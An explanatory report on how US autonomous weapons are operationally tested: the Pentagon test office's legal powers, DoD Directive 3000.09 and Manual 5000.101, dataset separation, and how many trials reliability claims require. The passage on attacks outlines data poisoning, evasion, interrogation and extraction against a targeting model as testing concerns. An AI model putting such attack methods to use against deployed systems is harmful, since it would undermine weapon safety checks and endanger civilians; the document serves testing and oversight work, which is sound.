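# How autonomous weapons are operationally tested, and what independent verification requires

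## What is operational testing, and what does the Pentagon's test office do?

An operational test is a trial of a new weapon by the troops who will use it, under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. In the United States, it takes place after engineers have finished most of their own trials but before the military buys the weapon in quantity. The Army, Navy and Air Force each run the operational tests of their own weapons. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a civilian office in the Department of Defense, approves the test plans for the largest programmes, reviews the data and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the weapon works. Since September 2025 the administration has called the department, commonly known as the Pentagon, the Department of War. Congress still uses "Department of Defense" in statutes (American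 Bar Association, 2026).

### Developmental and operational tests

Developmental testing starts much earlier than operational testing, during engineering, to find faults and check the system against its specification. Contractors and government testers share this work, but only the government conducts operational tests, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

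Suppose the Army orders a small attack drone with a required range of 20 kilometres. A company pilot flies it 22 kilometres on a calm day at the maker's airfield, and it passes. Months later, a platoon takes the same model on an exercise in which another unit jams radio links and satellite navigation. The drone's software will not start the motors without a satellite fix, so it never takes off. The range result is still true, but it doesn't show whether the platoon can use the drone against an enemy that jams, which is what the Army needed to know.

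Pentagon rules require the second trial before the Army buys in bulk. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs such trials, requires testers to give trained operators a production-representative system and expose it to the threats it is likely to meet during its service life, including gunfire, cyberattack, jamming and other electromagnetic interference, and AI-based threats. Operational testers may attend developmental tests and reuse the data if it meets their criteria, but a dedicated operational test must then cover whatever those tests left out.

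Testers judge the result on four criteria. Effectiveness is whether the weapon does its mission, which the grounded drone fails to do. Suitability is whether a unit can keep it working in service with the mechanics, spare parts and training the unit will actually have. Survivability is whether it withstands attack, and lethality is whether it destroys what it hits. The last two call for live-fire tests, which Congress defined in section 4172 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the part of federal law on the armed forces. To test survivability, testers fire the munitions an enemy would probably use at a vehicle loaded with its normal fuel and explosives, and look first at the likely casualties among its users. To test lethality, they fire the weapon at targets configured for combat.

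The survivability rule fits autonomous weapons awkwardly because it applies by default to major systems with features that protect their users in combat. A drone with nobody aboard has no such features, so the rule as written doesn't cover it unless the Secretary designates it.

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users need. In its two trials, the drone passed verification on range but failed validation because it couldn't launch under jamming, which nobody had written into the requirements. Developmental tests are mostly verification and operational tests mostly validation, though the match is loose. The distinction matters a good deal when software picks the targets. An engineer can verify that an image classifier correctly labels nine in ten tanks in a fixed set of pictures. Validation means determining whether a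 platoon can safely send a weapon with that classifier over a village.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's governing directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can attack without further input.

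The Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships against incoming missiles, belongs in this class when its crew sets it to automatic. Its radar searches for threats, its computer selects one and the gun fires, while a sailor watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen, even if it steers itself to them. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, a soldier locks the seeker onto a particular tank, fires and takes cover while the missile guides itself to the target. The MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, has no one aboard, but it isn't autonomous in the Pentagon's sense because a crew on the ground chooses the target and decides when to release a weapon. Testers therefore have to test how the Phalanx itself selects targets in automatic mode, whereas with the Reaper that choice is part of the crew's performance.

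People often confuse these terms, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 with an update of the directive pending, warns that loose usage can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment. US policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", although many people assume it does. Even before the 2023 revision, the policy had neither rule and instead required most such weapons to pass a senior review, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained.

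### Why Congress created the office

Until the 1980s the services had the final say on tests of their own weapons. In 1971 Congress began to intervene by requiring the Pentagon to report operational test results to it. According to the National Academies, the Deputy Secretary of Defense then told each service to set up a test command that was independent of the weapons' developers and eventual users and reported directly to the service's chief of staff. This separated the testers from the engineers somewhat, but both still answered to the same chief.

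Congress created the test office in 1983 because of scandals over two weapons, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The M16 rifle malfunctioned in soldiers' hands in Vietnam. The Sergeant York, a radar-directed anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, failed its tests, and the Secretary of Defense cancelled it in 1985. The Senate vote to create the office was 91 to 5, according to a letter to the Secretary of Defense released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Congress added the live-fire requirement in 1986, after a dispute over unrealistic survivability tests of the Bradley, an armoured infantry carrier.

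### What the law gives the test office

The President appoints the Director from civilian life, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss the Director but must tell Congress why. Section 139 of Title 10 sets these rules, and PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces it with the amendments of December 2025. The Director and staff are independent of every Pentagon official responsible for buying weapons. Until 1993, the section also required the Director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. Congress removed that requirement, and a year later gave the Director the right to communicate views directly to the Secretary without anyone else's approval.

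Most of the test office's practical power comes from section 4171 of the U.S. Code and applies at two moments. The first is before operational testing, which cannot begin on a major programme until the Director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing. The Director also decides how many drones, missiles or vehicles the Pentagon must buy for the test, which limits what the test can show.

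The second moment comes when the Pentagon wants to move beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batch used to start up the factory and provide weapons for testing. A major weapon cannot pass that point until its initial operational test is complete, and computer modelling or simulation alone does not count as a test. The Director then reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive the report before the Pentagon makes its final decision on full production. It must receive the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments but may not edit the report.

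Between these two moments, the Director can send observers to watch any operational test being prepared and carried out, and can see any Pentagon records or data the Director considers necessary. Since 2018, this access has explicitly included the data behind simulations, including evidence that a model is fit for use. Access to simulation data may be the most useful of these powers for a weapon whose makers have flown it far more often in simulation than in the air.

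The Director must also send Congress an annual report by 31 January, with an unclassified version. The report must discuss every waiver of, or deviation from, an approved test plan that year. In the letter from the Office of Senator Warren, the signatories complain that by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the unclassified annual reports from the test office's website. Section 139 doesn't require the Director to publish the unclassified version online, only to submit it to Congress, although the signatories maintain that Congress always intended the public to see it.

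In December 2025 Congress made changes to section 139 that are not obviously consistent with each other. It required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, and let the Director hire help from federally funded research centres. It also added a new duty at the top of the Director's list, which is to make sure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system.

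### Who does what

Four parties have a hand in testing a major weapon. In the case of the drone, if the Pentagon treated it as a major programme, they would divide the work like this:

| Party | What it does | Where its role stops |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Builds the drone, runs early developmental tests, supplies data | Its staff may not help conduct the initial operational test, except in support jobs they would also do in combat, and it may not set the criteria for judging the results |
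| Programme office | Manages the purchase and the developmental testing; its budget pays for the operational test | It leaves the operational test to the service test agency |
| Service test agency | Plans and runs the operational test with soldiers at the controls, and reports the results | It cannot start until the test office approves the plan |
| Test office | Approves the plan, observes, analyses the data, reports to the Secretary and Congress | It may only advise on developmental testing |

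The main service test agencies are the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, not the test office, oversees developmental testing. Outsiders often get this wrong. For example, a POGO fact sheet includes developmental testing in the test office's oversight, which section 139 rules out. The mistake probably comes from the oversight list, the register of supervised programmes, because the test office publishes it but the Under Secretary adds developmental programmes to it.

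This arrangement may change for autonomous weapons. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The House has no such provision, and the Senate's may not survive. If it does, the organisation that wants the weapons would also run their operational tests, which the 1971 reform was meant to prevent.

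### What the office cannot do

The test office runs few tests itself. It relies on the military services to carry out the test plans it approves and give it the results, so its rights to observe tests and see the data are very important.

The office also cannot veto a purchase. Under section 4171, the Pentagon must wait for the Director's opinion before starting full production, but it does not have to follow it. Even if the Director reports that a weapon is ineffective, the Secretary may approve full production. The Pentagon may also send a weapon to the troops before that decision, in which case the Director reports as soon as practicable afterwards. The Secretary may waive live-fire testing by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and explaining how the Pentagon will evaluate the weapon instead. In wartime, the President may suspend the live-fire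 requirement.

The Director can delay a major programme by withholding approval of its test plan until the plan is good enough. The test cannot begin without an approved plan, and the weapon cannot enter full production until the test is complete. This power applies only to major programmes, which are mostly the expensive ones, and a cheap drone can fall below the cost threshold. The Director may still designate the drone a major programme, which brings it under the rules on plan approval and reporting. But each designation adds work for an office whose authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 in mid-2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

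Congress has since created a way around the power to delay. Section 218 of the defence act of December 2025, reprinted under section 4171 in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, orders the Pentagon to set up an alternative test pathway. A programme on this pathway skips the initial operational test, and the Director may not demand a particular test plan or approve one in advance. The service must plan developmental and operational testing together and ensure that the government keeps the raw data. The Director gets unrestricted access to that data and evaluates it throughout the weapon's life. Supporters could fairly argue that this approach suits software that changes every few weeks better than one large trial at the end does. However, the Director can only criticise a weak test programme on this pathway, not stop it.

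The number of autonomous weapons that take this route will depend partly on how the section's wording is interpreted. The section covers programmes that the Secretary designates, and separately any programme "relating to software and covered hardware" begun after the act became law. Read literally, the second category needs no designation and could include many new autonomous weapons. According to a narrower reading in War on the Rocks, such programmes have access to the pathway but no guarantee of it.

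## What must a test of an autonomous weapon cover under US rules?

Two Pentagon documents add to the general testing rules when a weapon can choose its own targets. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines autonomous weapons, sets out what tests must establish and which weapons need approval from senior officials. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which the test office wrote, gives testers a procedure for weapons that use AI.

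A hypothetical loitering munition, a weapon that circles while waiting for a target, helps show what these rules involve. An infantry battalion launches the small winged munition over a square of farmland, ten kilometres on each side. It circles for up to forty minutes while software examines its camera images. If the software recognises an armoured vehicle, the munition dives on it and explodes. An operator watches on a tablet and can call off an attack, but the munition can attack without the operator's approval.

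The munition is an autonomous weapon, not a semi-autonomous one, because sending it after armoured vehicles does not count as selecting a target. Under the directive's glossary, an operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but a general class of targets, or even a single model of tank, is too broad.

### What the directive requires

Under the directive, the Army must test the munition until it has "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, in this case by hiding tanks under nets, setting out decoys and jamming the radio link. The munition must also attack only inside the square and within the forty minutes. If the wind carries it over the boundary, it must break off or get further input from the operator. And it must be robust enough that failures are rare and do limited harm.

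"Failure" here includes operators' mistakes, software errors, jamming, decoys and situations that nobody foresaw. If the munition attacks a combine harvester, that is an unintended engagement, whatever the cause. The Army has to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its mission. It doesn't have to eliminate the risk, which it could only do by never attacking anything. The directive doesn't set a figure for an acceptable level, but makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the choice of minimum thresholds.

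Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody designed, such as two munitions in the same square that keep steering around each other and never attack. They must repeatedly test the weapon against cyberattack and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. If the enemy starts welding metal cages onto its tanks, the Army needs to know whether a fix will take days or months.

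These requirements apply to every autonomous weapon, regardless of how the Pentagon buys it or whether it is on the oversight list. They also apply to weapons with no formal survivability requirement, so the Army can't cite the munition's lack of a crew as a reason to skip testing it. But the directive is department policy rather than law. If the munition were cheap and off the list, the Army would check its own testing.

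### Two senior reviews

Most new autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the same officials must approve again, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype, so the Army can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon an experiment and sending it to a unit in combat.

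At the first review, the officials verify that the munition's design keeps attacks within limits of time and place and takes account of risks to people and objects that aren't targets. They also check that the Army has a test plan whose rigour matches the harm an unintended engagement could do, and that lawyers have made a preliminary review. By the second review, tests must have assessed the munition's performance under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and the Army must have shown that it can reprogram the software fast enough to correct faults.

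Read literally, this requires the tests to assess performance but doesn't set a score that the munition must reach. The officials decide whether the results are good enough. The Director of the test office isn't one of those officials, although the office has a representative in the working group that advises them.

The directive exempts four classes of weapon from the reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
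- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment rather than people, such as the Phalanx gun;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers.

The loitering munition searches for targets, so it doesn't qualify as a defensive weapon even though an operator supervises it. The exemptions waive only the senior approvals, so the Phalanx and similar weapons still need all the testing described above.

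Approval also covers only what the officials reviewed. If the Army later wanted the munition to hunt rocket launchers in a city, the new targets and surroundings would probably require both reviews again.

If the military need is urgent, any of the officials involved may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The waiver doesn't cover the testing requirements, which are in a separate section of the directive. But without the second review, no senior official outside the Army would have to look at the munition's test results before troops used it. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, legislative text in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, would add a section to Title 10 requiring notification of such waivers.

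Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. In 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon with reporters, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### Changes since 2023

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and requires a review every year. The deadline has passed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide for now.

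The memorandum tells national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test AI systems rigorously. It doesn't itself loosen the testing requirements. The new directive has to be consistent with both instructions, so its testing requirements will depend largely on which tests its drafters consider unnecessary.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon issued a memo in January 2026 announcing that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. That aim doesn't by itself excuse any weapon from testing, and it is unclear whether the memo's detailed provisions do. The Secretary could suspend the directive or the manual by memo, because the department wrote both, but can't set aside the operational test that section 4171 requires by law.

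Under the acquisition reforms, the munition would still need realistic operational testing even on the alternative test pathway, which omits the initial operational test, because the directive covers every pathway. The bodies that do the testing may change, however. In September 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a reorganisation of autonomous warfare that includes a new purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding. According to the National Law Review, a joint task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment under the project.

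Hegseth has already made approval quicker for weapons that shoot down drones. A memo he signed on 28 September 2026, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, orders each service to use test results that another part of the government has already accepted. If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials must give interim approval so that troops can use the weapon while the documentation is completed. Some details may differ in the corrected copy that Hegseth has since issued (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

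The loitering munition doesn't benefit from this memo, but a supervised gun that defends a base against drones could, and it could also be exempt from the senior reviews. In that case, perhaps few people outside the unit's service would look closely at the gun's test results before it went into use.

There is also some evidence that AI projects don't always follow the Pentagon's existing guidance. KJZZ reports that GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, out of more than 300, for a review published in October 2026. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which is less binding than a directive. Still, if officials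 don't include such requirements at the start, testers have little to test against later.

### Who may see which data

The manual applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems throughout the department. The test office approves any exceptions for weapons on the oversight list. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which engineers show software many examples labelled with the right answer and adjust it until its answers match. The munition's software learned to recognise armoured vehicles this way, from labelled aerial pictures. Engineers call the trained software a model.

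Much of the procedure depends on keeping four collections of data apart:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it | For the munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model on it; nobody may use it to judge operational performance | Developer and testers | 200,000 labelled pictures of tanks, lorries, tractors and empty fields |
| Validation | The developer checks the model's progress and adjusts the training settings | Developer and testers | 20,000 more pictures from the same collection |
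| Test | Both sides measure what the finished model can do | Developer and testers | 20,000 pictures that give everyone the same score to discuss |
| Independent test | Testers find out how the model copes with data it has never met | Testers only | 1,000 new pictures, some with snow, smoke, nets and decoys |

The developer uses the validation dataset during training to check the model's progress, much like a practice exam. Despite its name, the dataset has little to do with validating a weapon, which means finding out whether the weapon does what its users need.

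The fourth dataset matters most to an operational tester. Suppose the developer photographed nearly all its tanks on one sandy range. The model may have learned to associate sand with tanks, and it would still do well on the first three datasets if all three came from the same collection. The testers' own pictures, showing tanks on wet grass and sand without tanks, would expose the mistake.

For this reason, the independent test dataset must not contain any items from the other three. It has to represent the conditions of real operations, drawing on existing scenarios such as the Pentagon's planning scenarios for future wars. It should include both familiar and unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs, such as a corrupted video frame. Some of the data may be synthetic. The dataset should also grow over time, partly because testers reveal some of its contents each time they explain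 a failure to the developer.

The programme manager, who runs the purchase, must work with the testers to establish a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. The testers hold back the part reserved for them, which prevents the developer from training on it. But banning items that appear in both the training and test data doesn't guarantee that the pictures differ in substance. If the testers' photographer went to the same sandy range a month later, the pictures would all be new but would show the same tanks and sand.

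### Model cards, data cards and contracts

Before testing starts, the programme's test strategy must include a data card and a model card. A data card describes where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is meant for. The munition's data card might record that the dataset has no pictures taken in snow and that the labellers counted burnt-out tanks as tanks. A model card gives the model's intended uses, its limitations and its scores under different conditions. The munition's model card might give a good score in clear daylight, a poor one at dusk and none for built-up areas.

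Testers can use the cards to decide what to test. If a card says the training data contains no snow, they can plan a winter flight. If it mentions burnt-out tanks, they can put a wreck in the square to see whether the munition is wasted on it. But much of the information has to come from the developer, so the cards are more useful for planning tests than as evidence.

Testers also need access to the model. The manual lists its design, its trained parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the training settings and the developer's computing environment. Testers are supposed to work with the programme manager to write this access into the purchase contract. If the Army signed the munition contract without these terms, it might have to buy the access later or do without. Without access, testers could see which vehicles the munition attacks but would have to guess why.

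The test strategy must also cover matters such as safety, how people and the machine work together, monitoring after fielding, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. It must identify which measures testers will need to repeat as the munition's sensors, its data or the threat changes.

### Testing the model alone

Testers can try the model on a computer before they put it in the munition. They would run it on the independent test dataset and calculate at least its accuracy, precision and recall. The manual makes this step optional but requires tests of the model inside the weapon.

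Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pictures show armoured vehicles. The model flags 110 pictures as armoured vehicles, 90 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of real armoured vehicles that it finds, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 90 out of 110, or about 82%. It also correctly leaves 880 of the other 900 pictures unflagged, so its accuracy, the share of all pictures it gets right, is 970 out of 1,000, or 97%.

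These scores depend on the mix of pictures. Over real farmland, perhaps only 10 of every 1,000 objects in view are armoured vehicles. If the model makes errors at the same rates, it will flag 9 of the 10 armoured vehicles and wrongly flag 22 of the 990 other objects. Accuracy rises slightly, to 97.7%, but precision drops to 29%, so most of the objects the munition would attack are things like tractors and lorries. A model that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. The independent test dataset should therefore represent the place where the Army will use the weapon, including how often each kind of object appears there.

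Training also involves chance, so the same pictures can produce a different model each time. If the developer retrains the munition's model overnight, the 90% recall from the previous day was measured on a different model. Test plans must therefore state when and how often the developer trains the model, including during the tests, and track the versions.

The manual also suggests techniques from software engineering. In fuzz testing, testers feed the model random and unexpected inputs, such as an upside-down picture or a frame full of static, to see whether it fails dangerously. In differential testing, they run two similar models on the same pictures and investigate any disagreements. This helps when testers haven't labeled every picture, but it won't catch a mistake that both models make.

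### Testing the whole weapon

Engineers often compress a model to fit it on the small chip inside the munition. Compression can change the model's outputs, so testers must consider its effects when they evaluate the weapon. The model's recall might be 90% on the developer's computer, which the battalion will never use, but 84% on the chip and 70% in flight, where vibration blurs the picture.

Testers then have to examine how the model works with the rest of the weapon and the people who operate it. They look at the consequences of errors as well as their frequency. For example, the model might mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle for half a second and then correct itself. This may do no harm if the munition requires several matching frames before it dives, but it could kill everyone on the bus if the munition commits to the attack after one frame.

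The operator may still be able to prevent this. The manual tells testers to find out whether users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether they notice something unexpected in time to react. Testers of the munition could stage an attack on an empty bus with an inert warhead and measure how long operators take to call it off. The result would depend on the tablet and the operators' training as much as on the model.

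Testers may combine live flights with simulation, because flights are expensive and some situations are too dangerous to stage. For example, they could fly two real munitions while soldiers in simulators control four more and a computer generates the enemy column. Testers also need to check the simulation, because if its tanks are too clean or its smoke too thin, the munition will look better than it is.

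For each stage, testers must record unexpected outcomes and explain why they believe the results hold across the whole range of conditions. For the munition, this would produce scores by light, weather and terrain, a log of every attack on the wrong object, and a list of untested conditions.

### Deciding whether the test is broad enough

The manual also requires the service test agency to define how it will judge whether its testing is adequate. It suggests measuring how the test data compare with the training data, because a test full of near copies of the training pictures proves little. It also suggests comparing the test data with the conditions where the munition will be used, including combinations of them. For example, the munition might recognise tanks in snow and tanks under nets but miss a tank under a net in snow.

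If light, weather, ground and camouflage each have three settings, there are 81 combinations. Combinatorial testing, another technique in the manual, can cover every pair of settings in nine well-chosen flights. Those flights could still miss a fault that appears only when three settings occur together, and one successful flight with a given pair shows only that the munition worked once.

The manual sets no minimum score for either measure, so testers have to choose their own and defend it. They can therefore require higher scores for a munition that will fly over villages than for one meant for the open sea, but two agencies could also set very different standards for similar weapons. The manual also leaves testers to decide how many flights are enough, which is a statistical question.

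### Attacks on the data and the model

Live-fire testing usually means shooting at a weapon or with it. For AI-enabled systems, the manual extends it to include attacks on the software and the data behind that software. It names four kinds of attack in addition to general "counter-AI techniques".

Data poisoning takes place before the battle. An attacker adds false examples to the training data, for instance pictures of tanks with a white stripe labelled as farm machinery, so that the enemy can later protect its tanks with white paint. In evasion, the attacker deceives the model on the battlefield without altering it. Nets, decoys and painted patterns could all do this. Interrogation means querying the model to learn how it responds. An enemy who captures an unexploded munition could show it hundreds of pictures and note which ones it treats as targets. Extraction means recovering specific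 information, such as which vehicles appeared in the training data.

For the munition, a test team playing the enemy might get one complete round and two weeks to work on it. The team could then list the patterns that hide a tank from the camera and how many hours each took to find. Testers would also need to look for patterns that make other things look like targets. If a few strips of tape make the model classify an ambulance as an armoured vehicle, an enemy could trick the battalion into attacking the ambulance.

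The result of this kind of test depends on the attackers' skill. Any weakness they find is real, but if they find none in two weeks, a better-equipped enemy with six months might still succeed.

### Reporting the results

The manual covers planning in detail but has only one sentence on reporting, which requires testers to deliver their reports under the department's general rules for operational and live-fire tests. That section gives no separate format for AI, and it doesn't require a table of the munition's errors by terrain or an account of how the testers assembled the independent test dataset.

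Much of this information should already be in the test strategy and plans, which must explain how the test data relates to the training data and which data is synthetic. A careful agency would also include it in the report. Otherwise, a senior official may read that the munition found 90% of armoured vehicles but not how many tractors it attacked.

### What the manual leaves out

The manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". It says it will be updated once test procedures for them mature, but gives no date. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, with rewards for good results. Generative AI produces text, pictures or plans. "Other advanced types" is vague, but it can't mean all deep learning, the technique behind most modern image recognition, because the manual explicitly covers that. The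 manual also tells testers to plan for hallucinations, even though they are a typical fault of the generative AI it excludes.

Suppose the maker adds to the munition a route planner, trained by reinforcement learning to search the square efficiently, and a language model that turns an officer's typed order into a search area. The manual's procedure still applies to the part that recognises vehicles, but not to the two new parts, although they determine where the munition goes and therefore what it can attack.

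The Army would still have to test these parts, because neither the directive nor the law on operational testing of major weapons exempts particular kinds of AI. But there is no procedure for doing so, and the existing one doesn't transfer easily. Testers can hold back labelled pictures from an image recogniser, but no picture has a right answer attached for a route planner, and each turn the planner makes changes what the camera sees next. Testers would have to hold back whole scenarios and make sure that the developer's simulator had never contained anything too similar. The language model is difficult to test for a different reason. Officers can phrase the same order in countless ways and several search areas may be acceptable, so somebody has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can calculate an error rate.

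Tests of the complete munition would catch some of these faults, because a bad route or the wrong search area would be visible in flight. But the number of test flights is limited, and a planner that fails in one situation in ten thousand will probably work correctly on every flight.

If the language model runs on a computer at headquarters instead of inside the munition, it may also fall outside the directive, which doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition that would include software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under that definition, headquarters software that selects targets could need the same reviews as the munition.

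### Later guidance

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is mainly for government teams that run developmental tests. It covers autonomous systems that act physically in the world, whether their behaviour comes from machine learning or from complex programmed rules, and it doesn't exclude reinforcement learning. It has sections on software that continues to learn and on components whose inner workings testers can't see.

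The manual mostly lists what testers must do, while the guidebook describes problems, many of them unsolved, and recommends methods. It describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often vague or untestable, and the Pentagon's measures of teamwork between people and autonomous systems as neither comprehensive nor mature. Engineers could use the guidebook to find faults in the munition's route planner before the operational test. But its advice isn't binding, and a service test agency must still try the planner with soldiers under combat conditions, even if it did well in developmental testing. The guidebook also excludes decision aids that don't act physically, so it doesn't cover the language model at headquarters either.

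The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense, acting through the Director of the National Security Agency, 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Two White House officials review the methods before publication, and some of the methods may remain classified. It isn't yet clear whether they will include a procedure for operational tests of weapons. If they don't, a service test agency that receives the munition with its new planner has to devise its own method and, if the munition is on the oversight list, persuade the test office to accept it.

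## How much can a limited number of trials prove?

The Department of Defense manual leaves the number of test flights to the loitering munition's testers, who have to calculate it from how reliable the munition must be and how much risk they will accept of passing one that isn't. A few dozen flights are usually enough to expose a bad weapon, but not to show that serious errors are rare.

### Counting flights without a failure

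Suppose there is a tank in the square on every test flight, and the Army counts a flight as a success if the munition attacks the tank and nothing else. The munition's reliability, R, is the probability that one flight succeeds. If the flights are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. A munition with a reliability of 90% has a 35% chance of succeeding on ten flights in a row, so ten straight successes are weak evidence that a munition's reliability is above 90%.

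Testers therefore need enough flights that a substandard munition would seldom get through them all. They choose a confidence level, C, and accept a risk of 1 − C that a munition just short of the standard will pass. This means setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of flights:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For a reliability of 0.90 at 90% confidence, this is −2.303 divided by −0.105, or 21.9, so the munition has to make 22 flights without a failure. Higher standards quickly become expensive:

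| Reliability to be shown | Confidence | Flights if none may fail | Flights if one may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 22 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below a given level, testers need roughly three divided by that rate in test flights, all without a failure. For a rate of one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 flights, which would take ten months at ten flights a day.

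A 90% confidence level means that a munition with a reliability below 0.90 would pass the test no more than one time in ten. People easily misread it as a 90% chance that the munition's reliability is at least 0.90.

The last column of the table lists more flights because a substandard munition is more likely to pass when one failure is allowed. Testers must add the probability of exactly one failure, n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹, to the probability of none, and fly enough trials to bring the sum down to 1 − C. If one of the 22 flights fails, confidence that reliability is at least 0.90 drops from 90% to 66%.

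Flying another 16 times at that point does not justify claiming the 38-flight result if the testers would also have stopped after 22 clean flights. A munition just short of the standard would then have two chances to pass, so its overall probability of passing would be about 14% instead of 10%.

Good weapons can also easily fail a test that allows no failures. A munition with a true reliability of 0.95 exceeds the 0.90 standard, but it would fail the 22-flight test about two times in three.

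### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the flights are independent, that the munition stays the same throughout and that test conditions match real use. All three assumptions are questionable for an autonomous weapon.

Independent trials are difficult to run because software doesn't wear out or break at random. In 1993 the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program gives either a right or a wrong answer to each input, and that failures look random only because the inputs vary. Ten flights over the same tank in the same light may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Using a fresh munition for each flight helps to find loose wires, but every munition carries the same software, with the same faults.

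The munition often changes too, because the developer will want to fix whatever caused a failure. Strictly, the count of trials then starts again from zero, as it may after later software updates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a fix can introduce a new fault and could make the software worse by any amount. Testers can gain confidence in the fix only by running the repaired version for a long time.

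Some statistical models try to avoid starting again by projecting reliability from the times between successive failures. But further testing improves reliability less and less, because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

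The third assumption concerns the operational profile, which is the range of conditions the munition will meet in use and how often each occurs. Suppose it snows on 5% of missions, and the munition always fails in snow but never otherwise. Its overall reliability is 0.95. If testers draw 22 flights at random from the profile, there is a 32% chance that none will be in snow, in which case the munition will pass with a perfect score. Littlewood and Strigini also write that reliability in one environment can't yet be converted into reliability in another, and give the example of operating systems that are much more dependable at some sites than at others. A weapon's profile also depends partly on the enemy, who may well choose to move tanks when it snows.

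### Too many combinations to fly

Testers could try to solve this by testing every combination of conditions separately. The earlier example had 81 combinations of light, weather, ground and camouflage. Adding target speed, jamming, decoys and search height, with three settings each, makes eight factors and 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. Flying each combination once at ten flights a day would take almost two years. Showing a reliability of 0.90 at 90% confidence in every combination would take 144,342 flights.

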